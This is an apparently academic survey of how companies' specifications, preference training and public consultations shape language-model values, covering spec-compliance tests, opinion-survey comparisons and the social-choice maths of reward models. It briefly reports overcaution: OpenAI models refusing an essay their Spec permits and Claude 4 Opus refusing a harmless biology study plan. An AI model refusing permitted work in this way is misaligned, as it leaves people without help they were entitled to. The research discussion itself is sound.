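A published specification is better evidence of intention, because in it the company states its aims. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the company's rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how authority is divided. OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Other companies that build on the models direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and those companies.

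If a model followed this document perfectly, OpenAI's mark on it would be the rule that the model should help people pursue what matters to them, but the aims would often be the user's. The model could then give different answers to two users with different moral views while following OpenAI's wishes both times. On questions where the user's aims should count, a single ethical utility fitted to such a model would mostly describe the values of whoever wrote the prompts.

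In their stress test of model specifications, Zhang and colleagues review several ways a company can train a model to follow written rules. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers, and the model then compares answers in place of human annotators. A second method breaks the rules into yes-or-no checks, such as whether an answer contains profanity, and adds the results to the reward. A third, deliberative alignment, teaches the model to reason through the text of the safety rules before it answers.

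The content of such documents can come from outside the company. Zhang and colleagues mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service as sources for constitutional principles. A developer that trains a model on a principle from the Declaration is passing on a principle it adopted from the United Nations.

Current models also may not follow a document their developer has published. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, quotes OpenAI as saying that its present models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. Anyone who tests an OpenAI model from late 2026 against the October text is therefore partly testing it against rules it had not yet been fully trained to follow.

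### How closely models follow the rules

For their stress test, Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in conversations with Claude, and had language models turn the pairs into requests. In one, a user wants a paragraph assuring a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and their answers were scored from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). The models' scores differed widely on more than 70,000 requests.

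The researchers used three judge models to check whether answers from OpenAI's five models followed the company's April 2025 Spec. An answer failed if most of the judges found that it broke the rules or that its compliance was unclear.

| Requests (1,000 sampled from each set) | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI's models disagree strongly | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

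Five very different answers are likely to include at least one bad one, so the figure of 82.1 percent is less surprising than it looks. They should also include at least one good one, which makes the rise from 1.1 to 5.1 percent in requests that all five models fail more informative. Zhang and colleagues trace many of these failures to the Spec itself. For some requests, models cannot follow both its instruction to assume that users have good intentions and its instruction to avoid helping with harm.

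Models can also give the same response and still depart from the Spec. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Spec they should present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. In a comparable example in the Spec, the model should help a tobacco company without moral comment. The refusal could reflect the judgment of staff or annotators, or the pretraining text.

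Disagreements among the judges limit these findings. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of the answers as problematic, compared with 35.5 percent for o3 and 36.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided one. o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude rejected it because it left out established science.

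The October 2026 revision may not have changed this much. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions line by line and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the Spec requires in difficult cases. OpenAI's models also disagreed most in those cases.

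Developers also influence answers without training, through standing instructions that a model receives with every user message. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about how well they work. Some studies report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe answers, while others report that models don't reliably act on the values they are given. Most providers keep these instructions secret and can change them quickly, so an outsider may not know whether a chatbot's answers changed because of a new model or new instructions.

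### Intentions, opinions and business interests

Zhang and colleagues name pretraining text, post-training data and specifications as possible causes of the different priorities they found across companies' models, such as Claude's emphasis on ethical responsibility. Their design cannot separate these causes. It may also have favoured the finding about Claude, because the list of values came from Claude's conversations and Claude 4 Opus decided which values each answer expressed. A judge model from another company might have found ethical responsibility in other models' answers.

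Some differences between companies' products have causes other than the models' preferences. Claude 4 Opus refused far more biology requests than its refusals on other topics would suggest, including a harmless request for a synthetic biology study plan. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a separate safety filter that Anthropic ran alongside the model. The refusals therefore reflect Anthropic's policy and are weak evidence of what Claude would have chosen.

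Even when a preference comes from post-training, the company may not hold it as a value. Management may have intended it, or annotators and staff may have passed on their own opinions without being told to. The company may have trained for it because customers pay for it or the law requires it. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu built its model for the Chinese market, which would make some of the model's views a business decision that Baidu might reverse in another market. They also mention local legal constraints on what models may say, and a company can obey a censorship law without agreeing with it.

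Models sometimes contradict their developers' known views. When a user demanded to know which American presidential candidate to vote for, Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris, though xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had campaigned for Donald Trump. This is only one anecdote, but it is hard to explain if models simply adopt the opinions of the people in charge.

Comparisons between companies also hide what their models have in common. Buyl and colleagues subtract the average across models before comparing groups, so any view that all 19 models share disappears from the results. The subtraction suits their purpose because they reject the idea of a neutral baseline. There is some evidence of shared views, however. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* gave a political questionnaire to seven open models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of each statement. Larger models leaned more towards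 the libertarian left, and the models tested included both Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. If American and Chinese companies' models share a leaning, it is unlikely to represent any one company.

### One base model, two specifications

A controlled experiment could separate some of these causes. A research team would take one base model and post-train two copies of it under different specifications, keeping the requests, the amount of training and the model that drafts the example answers the same. It would then repeat this with a second base model from another country. Suppose the four resulting models approved of the footbridge push this often:

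| | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | 20% | 60% |
| Base model 2 | 30% | 70% |

Changing the specification would then shift approval by 40 points, and changing the base model would shift it by 10. If the numbers were reversed, the written rules would matter much less than the effects of pretraining. The team would also need to run each combination several times to see how much results vary by chance, and to test a reworded version of each specification with the same meaning. If rewording alone moved approval by 30 points, a 40-point gap would be weak evidence that the rules' content made the difference.

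The most informative test questions would be ones that neither document mentions. A model can reject the footbridge push just by following a rule, but one that also answers unfamiliar dilemmas as the document's authors would has learned something closer to their values. To check this, the authors would have to answer the test questions before training begins. Other staff and the annotators could answer them separately, which would show whether a model had moved towards the company's official position or towards the opinions of the people who trained it. Having two companies train the same base model on the same specification would show how much the result depends on their unwritten habits.

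Testing all the models in several languages would help researchers avoid mistaking the effect of the prompt's language for the developer's influence. Bladon and Bent also recommend testing models such as OLMo, whose developers release versions from successive stages of training, to learn which part of post-training causes a shift. Outside researchers could do all of this with small open models, but not with Claude, GPT or Gemini.

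## How closely models match the public, and whether the public authorised them

Outside researchers can give Claude and GPT the questionnaires that pollsters give to people and see how closely the models' answers match the public's. Whether the public authorised a model's values depends instead on who chose them and whether anyone else had a say.

### Scoring a model as a survey respondent

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) popularised this kind of comparison. It compared models' answers to about 1,500 American poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries, using 2,556 questions from international surveys. *Which Humans?* (Atari and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT's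 answers with those in the World Values Survey. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. Companies have since replaced the models these studies tested.

Newer results come from Europe. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which has 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put its questions on values and opinions, such as trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights, to ten models. Each model answered every question 20 times, in English, and the researchers compared its most frequent answer with each respondent's:

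agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 5, the range is 4, so if a person answers 2 and a model answers 5, their agreement is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. (The paper's main text divides by the number of answer options, but its appendix calls the divisor the scale range, and only the range gives complete disagreement a score of 0.) The model's overall score is its average agreement across questions and people.

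| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 |
| Mistral Large | 0.708 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 0.584 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning effort | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 |

The formula measures distance, so a score of 0.745 doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4.7 agrees with people on three questions out of four. The formula also favours cautious answers. If people are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.70, while one that always answers 1 scores 0.50. Wightman and colleagues single out the two highest scorers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, for often choosing the middle of the scale. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) similarly found that when models portrayed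 the cultures of different countries, the portrayals were nearly all alike and close to the middle.

The scores also depend on chance variation in the models' answers. When Wightman and colleagues resampled the 20 answers, DeepSeek V4's score ranged from about 0.59 to 0.65. They conclude that a model's own score means little, but the differences between groups of people are stable.

### Which Europeans the models resemble

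Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, with a gap of 0.09 averaged over the ten models. On a five-point scale, this is about a third of a step per question. The gap between these countries was larger than the gap for any social characteristic.

Within the population, people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs were closer to the models. People who live comfortably on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who find it very difficult. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, who were the furthest from the models of any social group, and religious people generally scored lower than non-religious people. Women scored slightly higher than men, by less than 0.01. People living on farms or in the countryside also scored above average, as did those who spend little or no time online, so closeness to the models was not limited to wealthy city dwellers.

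Wightman and colleagues tested whether differences in education, income and religion explain gaps between countries, such as the one between Sweden and Bulgaria. They reweighted each country's respondents to give every country roughly the same social make-up, and the differences between countries hardly shrank. Country and 15 social characteristics together explained between 28 and 43 percent of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, so most of the variation is between people who share a country and those characteristics.

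Questions about homosexuality and the position of women may account for some of these gaps, because most models either refuse them or answer in favour of equal rights. The researchers had to drop eight questions that at least one model refused every time, including several on controversial topics. The scores therefore leave out some of the questions on which models and traditional respondents might differ most.

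### Matching the average, the majority or the spread

An average can hide people a model never agrees with. Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether terminally ill patients should have a right to assisted dying and whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt, with answers from 1 to 5. Eighty answer 5 to both questions, and 20 answer 1 to both.

| Model's answers | Average score | Score with the 20 |
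|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Always 4 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Always 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 in 80 percent of runs, 1 in the rest | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The model that always answers 5 has the best average, although it disagrees completely with a fifth of the population. When the score falls in proportion to distance, the best single answer is always the median person's, however many people are far from it. The last model reproduces the division of opinion exactly but scores worse. In the European study, the difference wouldn't have shown up, because the researchers kept only each model's most frequent answer.

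Other measures reward the opposite behaviour. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, gave 19 models dilemmas about a self-driving car in 107 languages. They calculated how often each model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. They then compared these six percentages with the choices in the Moral Machine data, which contain about 40 million human judgments. A model's misalignment is the distance between the two sets:

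misalignment = √( Σ (model's share − people's share)² )

The score can range from 0 to √6 (about 2.45). Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, scored below 0.6, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 24 percentage points on each of the six preferences. GPT-4o mini did worst, largely because it chose the same side almost every time. For example, it spared humans over pets in 100 percent of cases, which matched the majority's preference but worsened its score because a minority of people chose the pets. Under the European formula, always siding with the majority would have improved its score.

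Jin and colleagues set the models to give the same answer whenever they received the same prompt, so a model's percentage reflects differences between scenarios rather than disagreement between people. A model that spares the young in 80 percent of scenarios isn't equivalent to a public in which 80 percent of people would spare the young in every scenario.

The study's most encouraging result is that, for most models, misalignment was only weakly related to how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. But all 19 models date from 2024 or earlier, and many refused to answer dilemmas about gender or status until the researchers wrote the opening words of the answer for them.

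A model can also match the public's spread on every question and still give combinations of answers that nobody gives. If the last model in the table drew its two answers independently, its answers would support assisted dying and oppose adoption, or the reverse, in 32 percent of runs, though none of the 100 people hold either combination of views. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tests for this by comparing how answers correlate in models and in people. When a small Mistral model reasoned before answering, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as those of some other Western countries are. But its pattern of correlations was further from the American one (a distance of 1.62) than any two countries' patterns in the study were from each other (at most 0.95). Its answers were more strongly correlated than people's.

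Whether any of this counts as representation depends on what the model is for. If it has to make one decision for everybody, matching the median or the majority has some democratic appeal. If it advises millions of people separately and always gives the majority's answer, none of them will get the minority's. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) lists three alternatives: presenting the full range of reasonable answers, adopting a particular perspective on request, or giving answers in the same proportions as a population. A model that explained both sides of the assisted dying debate might serve the 20 dissenters well, but it would not produce a number for the European formula. Sorensen also found that current instruction tuning makes models worse at matching the spread of opinion, which fits the evidence that post-training can exaggerate majorities.

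### When a change of format moves the score

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that such scores may depend more on the questionnaire's format than on the model. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' dataset. In one test they reversed the order of the answer options, and in another they asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Either change often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model could therefore appear to resemble Japan or Brazil depending on the format a study used.

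They also revisited the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when a four-point scale forced it to state a preference, but when a five-point scale included "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

This second result is less damaging than it looks, because it shows only that GPT-4o doesn't rank lives when it can avoid doing so. It doesn't show that the model's forced choices are random, since random choices would tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A hospital that let the model answer "no preference" would see equal treatment, but one that made it choose might not.

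Later studies suggest that the instability depends on the kind of change. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured how often models kept their most common answer across versions of a question. For opinion questions, the figure was 93 percent when the researchers replaced words with near-synonyms, but only 33 percent when they rearranged the options. The 33 percent may exaggerate the instability. Rearranging the options lowered the figure to 49 percent even on factual questions, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers compared the content of the chosen options or just their letters. If they compared letters, a model that picked the same answer every time would look inconsistent. Kamal and colleagues conclude that surveys of models are still useful if researchers report how much the results vary between formats.

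The instability also depends on the model and the type of task. *DelegationBench* (2026) asked ten models whether an AI agent should act or ask first in 48 situations, and put the question in five formats. Between formats, the share of cases in which the model chose to act changed by at most 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 53 for GPT-OSS 20B. Balancing the order of the options brought every model closer to the human annotators' votes, though one model barely improved. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed models' scores on a values questionnaire by about 9 percent, but changed their decisions in concrete scenarios by 2.5 percent.

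Models' answers can also change without coming to resemble people's. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) found that rearranging multiple-choice options changed the choices of all six models it tested, but no arrangement brought those choices close to people's.

The European study doesn't fully answer the objection, because Wightman and colleagues used one wording throughout and varied only which of the models' answers they counted. Still, the group differences look similar across models from four companies, and question layout alone seems unlikely to place all of them closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians.

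### Which public

"The public" might mean a model's users, the citizens of one country or all of humanity, and researchers often decide which by how they weight their data. Wightman and colleagues and Jin and colleagues made different choices, both defensible. Wightman and colleagues did not weight countries by population, so that large countries wouldn't dominate. With 842 respondents from Iceland and 2,420 from Germany, an Icelander counts about 70 times as much as a German in their overall score. Jin and colleagues weighted languages by their number of speakers, so Chinese counts far more than Icelandic.

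These publics want different things from AI. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) had people choose between paired descriptions of AI. About 24 percent of European Americans preferred an AI with feelings and emotions to one without, compared with 44 percent of African Americans and 82 percent of Chinese respondents.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an imaginary AI model, in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached a quarter. Those who explained what they meant by truth disagreed. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides of an argument so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that are unpopular or "politically incorrect". An AI that deferred to scientific consensus would satisfy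 the first group but annoy the people who wanted unpopular facts.

Other requests conflicted. Of the 15 percent who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 percent were in favour and 33 percent against. Guardrails, the restrictions on what a model will say, came up in 11 percent of the answers. Of the people who mentioned them, 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent didn't, often calling them censorship.

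These percentages reflect what respondents thought to mention in answers that averaged 40 words, so the 51 percent who didn't mention truthfulness presumably still don't want to be lied to. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that their findings expose fundamental problems in current training methods, but they didn't train or test a reward model. They do show that matching "what people want" would require somebody to choose between incompatible requests.

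A model might avoid the choice by adopting the views of the user's own public. The models that Khan and colleagues tested did this badly. When they were prompted to answer like people from a given country, the gap between their answers and those people's was on average 6.1 times the gap between different countries' answers. Optimising the prompts reduced this to 1.9 times, which still left the models further from a country's people than other countries were on average.

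### Asking the public to write or review the rules

Two companies have asked members of the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 American adults to help draft a constitution for a chatbot, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

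Polis sorts people into groups with similar voting records, and here it found two. The organisers favoured statements with support in both groups, using a score that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A statement that 80 percent of each group supports scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the groups are equally large, a statement that everybody in the first group and 60 percent of the second supports also has 80 percent support overall, but it scores 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60. The groups split over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights or the other way round, and the constitution includes neither rule.

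Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements and reworded the rest as training principles. About half of the content overlapped with the company's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each version. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias. The project remained an experiment, though Anthropic later added a principle on disability from it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

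In OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible answers to contested requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, then used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. It reported that participants mostly agreed with the Spec. The company adopted some of the proposed changes and postponed or rejected others.

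The two procedures could give different results even with the same participants. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the qualities people say they want in AI answers with the answers they rate highly. Stated priorities and ratings were practically unrelated when the researchers measured those qualities from text features, but positively related when they used other participants' impressions of the answers. People who endorse a rule may therefore dislike some of the answers it produces. Neither company asked its participants about both rules and answers.

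### Consultation and consent

In both projects the company decided whom to ask, how to settle disagreements and what to do with the result. The participants didn't vote on the final rules and couldn't block or withdraw them. OpenAI's participants judged the 2025 Spec, which the company has since reorganised. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one effort to make constitutional AI participatory, and they point out that it included only Americans, although people all over the world use the models.

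Citizens' assemblies are usually advisory too, and few people think them worthless for that reason, so one could argue that this standard is too strict. But an assembly advises a parliament that voters elected and can remove, and a company has no such mandate from the public. Customers have some influence, since they can leave, but someone who picks a chatbot because it writes good code hasn't endorsed its answers about euthanasia.

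The consultations gave some people a limited say over some rules, which is more than the people who wrote the pretraining text had. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) asked whether companies should be allowed to train models on copyrighted material without the owners' explicit consent. Of 212 members of the public, 90 percent said no and 4 percent said yes. Of 76 AI researchers and developers, 64 percent said no and 31 percent said yes. The respondents were mostly European and came largely through mailing lists and social media, so the percentages don't describe any country's population. The question also concerned the use of people's work, and someone could let a company train on an essay without wanting the model to adopt the essay's moral views.

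## How preference training combines people's conflicting judgments

Even if a company trained a reward model on the judgments of a perfect random sample of the public, and everyone sampled agreed to take part, those people would still disagree about whether to push the man off the footbridge. The model's values would then depend on which voting rule the training formula amounts to.

### From the loss to the Borda score

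A reward model learns its scores by minimising the *Bradley–Terry loss*. Each comparison adds

ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

to the total. A comparison costs 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the winner leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. When annotators share the same preferences and only make random errors, minimising this loss recovers those preferences. When they truly disagree, no set of scores can satisfy everyone, and the loss determines the compromise.

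Halpern and colleagues describe this compromise in an ideal case, where each answer can have any score and the data show exactly what share of annotators prefer each answer to every other. The reward then ranks the answers by their *Borda scores*. An answer's Borda score is the share of annotators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

The proof is short. Raising the score of an answer y slightly changes the total loss in proportion to the gap between the share of comparisons that the scores predict y will win and the share it really wins. At the minimum this gap must be zero for every answer, so

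average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = share of comparisons that y wins

Here z runs over all the answers in the pool, each counted as often as it comes up for comparison, and y's comparison with itself counts as half a win on both sides of the equation. The left side depends on y only through r(y) and rises with it, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

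### An answer that loses the vote and wins the training

Suppose annotators rank three answers to the footbridge question. Answer A rejects the push, B sets out both sides without a verdict, and C approves of the push. Sixty percent rank them A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
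| A (rejects) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B (both sides) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C (approves) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority of annotators prefer A to each of the other answers, but training favours B. If all three pairs come up equally often, minimising the loss puts B 0.31 points above A, and A 1.24 points above C. These scores predict that only 42 percent of annotators prefer A to B, when 60 percent do. The prediction is wrong because the same scores must also fit the annotators' unanimous preference for B over C. If the language model was equally likely to give A or B before preference optimisation, the reweighting formula makes B about 2.5 times as likely as A when β is 3, and 21 times as likely when β is 10.

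This outcome may be reasonable, since B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40 percent. The Borda rule favors broadly acceptable answers, and critics object that bland answers therefore beat distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. On moral questions, the bland answer often takes no side. The rule may be one reason chatbots hedge, though training on neutral example answers has the same effect.

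Reducing split judgments to majority labels, a common practice, can reverse the result. According to Halpern and colleagues, it turns the Borda rule into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. A beats B and C, and B beats C, so A comes first.

### Which answers the annotators compare

If the company leaves C out of the comparisons, A beats B by 60 to 40 and training favours A. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, and no annotator prefers C to B, yet C decides which of the two wins. (By Arrow's theorem, no democratic ranking rule avoids this kind of problem entirely.)

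The ranking also depends on how common C is in the pool. When both answers in a comparison are drawn at random from the pool, B has a higher Borda score than A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. If one of ten answers is C, A comes first. Adding two paraphrases of C raises its share to three in twelve, and B comes first.

Near-duplicates like these are common because language models usually write the answers that annotators compare, and a model often expresses the same few ideas in slightly different words. The number of versions of an idea in the pool is little evidence of what people want. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that standard reward training is sensitive to near-duplicates. To correct this, they proposed weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in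 the pool. Training then multiplies each comparison's loss by the weights of both answers, so answers in a crowded region count for less.

In their illustration, the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the pool has answers at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the (1, 1) answer at (0.9, 1) cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The closer the copy is to the original, the less the rewards change.

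Procaccia and colleagues also tested the repair on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, adding near-copies of descriptions moved the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted version, the rewards hardly changed. The experiment used one question and no human annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often duplicates cause problems in practice.

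For moral questions, the method is weakest in how it measures the closeness of answers. The proof assumes that people value similar answers almost equally. But "you should push him" and "you should not push him" are opposite verdicts in nearly the same words, and a measure that placed them close together would treat them as copies. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most research on social choice and AI alignment avoids the issue by treating answers as an unstructured list.

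The weights also don't make the result neutral. They would stop paraphrases from affecting it, but it would still depend on how the developer maps the possible answers. In the footbridge example, B would win if the answers nearest to C filled more than a fifth of the map, and A would win if they filled less.

### When everyone agrees and the model does not

In the ideal case, training at least respects unanimity, so if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. A real reward model, however, has to score answers that weren't in its training data, so it can't set each answer's score independently and instead relies on features that many answers share.

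In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest such model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that when this model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide range of similar losses, it can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less. Their proof uses six answers with two features each. In the version below, the first feature could be firmness and the second politeness. Sixty percent of annotators give these features weights of 1 and 4, and the other 40 percent give them weights of −1 and 0.

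| Answer | Firmness, politeness | Majority's score | Minority's score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.9, 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.9, 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The majority weights printed in the paper, 1 and 1, would not produce the ranking it describes, but 1 and 4 do.)

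Everyone prefers answer 5 to answer 6, the majority because it is more polite and the minority because it is less firm. In each of the other 14 pairs, the majority's choice gets 60 percent of the votes, and firmness alone explains most of this pattern. Training therefore gives firmness a weight of about 0.22 and politeness a weight of about 0.09. Answer 5 then scores lower than answer 6 because it loses more for being less firm than it gains for being more polite.

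The reversal here is tiny, and complete agreement is rare in real data. Large reward models also learn their own features instead of using a fixed list, although Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that richer models can fail the same way. The result matters mainly because every standard voting rule passes this test. It also means a model can contradict all of its annotators without anyone at the company intending it.

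Switching to majority labels doesn't help. Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule based only on which side has the majority can violate unanimity too. Their alternative, which builds on the Copeland rule, considers only rankings that some set of feature weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It then fills each place in turn with whichever answer can still go there and wins the most majority contests. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than Bradley–Terry training, but making it efficient for large numbers of answers is still an open problem.

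### What comparisons leave out

An annotator who picks A over B doesn't say by how much. If one person's choices were slightly random, repeating the same comparison many times would reveal how strongly that person prefers one answer, because people make more errors when two answers are close. Pooling different people's choices loses this information.

For example, one annotator in ten might prefer A by 10 points on the reward scale, while the other nine prefer B by 0.22. The first annotator almost always picks A, and the others pick it 44 percent of the time, so A wins half of all comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But A's average reward is 0.8 points higher than B's. Procaccia and colleagues proved that even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited data, no training method can reliably recover the average of people's rewards.

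Moral questions have this structure when they matter greatly to a small group and only slightly to everyone else. Whether the group's stronger feelings should count for more is a separate question, and asking it assumes that one person's points are worth as much as another's.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far a training method can fall short of the best possible average utility. They let each person's utility for an answer range from 0 to 1 and assumed that people choose by the same formula as for reward models, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number η. People make fewer errors when η is higher. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any model could achieve to the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the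 average utility that was possible.

| η | Choices of an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The third column follows the formula (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)), and the fourth column is its square. Borda's true worst case may be below the limit, but it grows at least in proportion to η. The guarantees get worse as annotators become more reliable, because people who always pick the answer they prefer never reveal how much they prefer it.

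The worst case resembles the example of the one annotator in ten. With η at 5, suppose that 20 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while 80 percent value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But every answer wins about half of its comparisons, so no one can tell from the data which one is special. With many answers to choose from, any method will probably choose one of the others.

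These limits apply when each person makes one comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the full distribution of preferences. The time people take to decide is also evidence of how strongly they feel. A company that wanted to account for strength of preference could therefore collect much better data at little extra cost, as long as it recorded which judgments came from the same person.

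The penalty for drifting from the earlier model can increase the distortion. In an example by Gölz and colleagues, most people like answer A a little, a tiny minority loves answer B, and most people love a third answer that the starting model almost never gives. The penalty keeps the third answer rare, so training can in effect only choose between A and B. Nearly all the comparisons are against the third answer, and B wins slightly more of these than A because of its few enthusiasts. Training then favours B, although A's average utility is far higher. In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with η. The example relies on annotators mostly comparing answers that the model rarely gives, and nobody has yet determined the worst-case distortion when the compared answers come from the model itself.

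### Voting with lotteries

Some methods, such as *maximal lotteries*, don't use a reward score. A maximal lottery assigns each answer a probability so that, in the annotators' pairwise votes, a random draw from it beats or ties with a draw from any other lottery. If one answer beats every other by majority, it gets all the probability. In the footbridge example, that answer is A, however many copies of C are in the pool.

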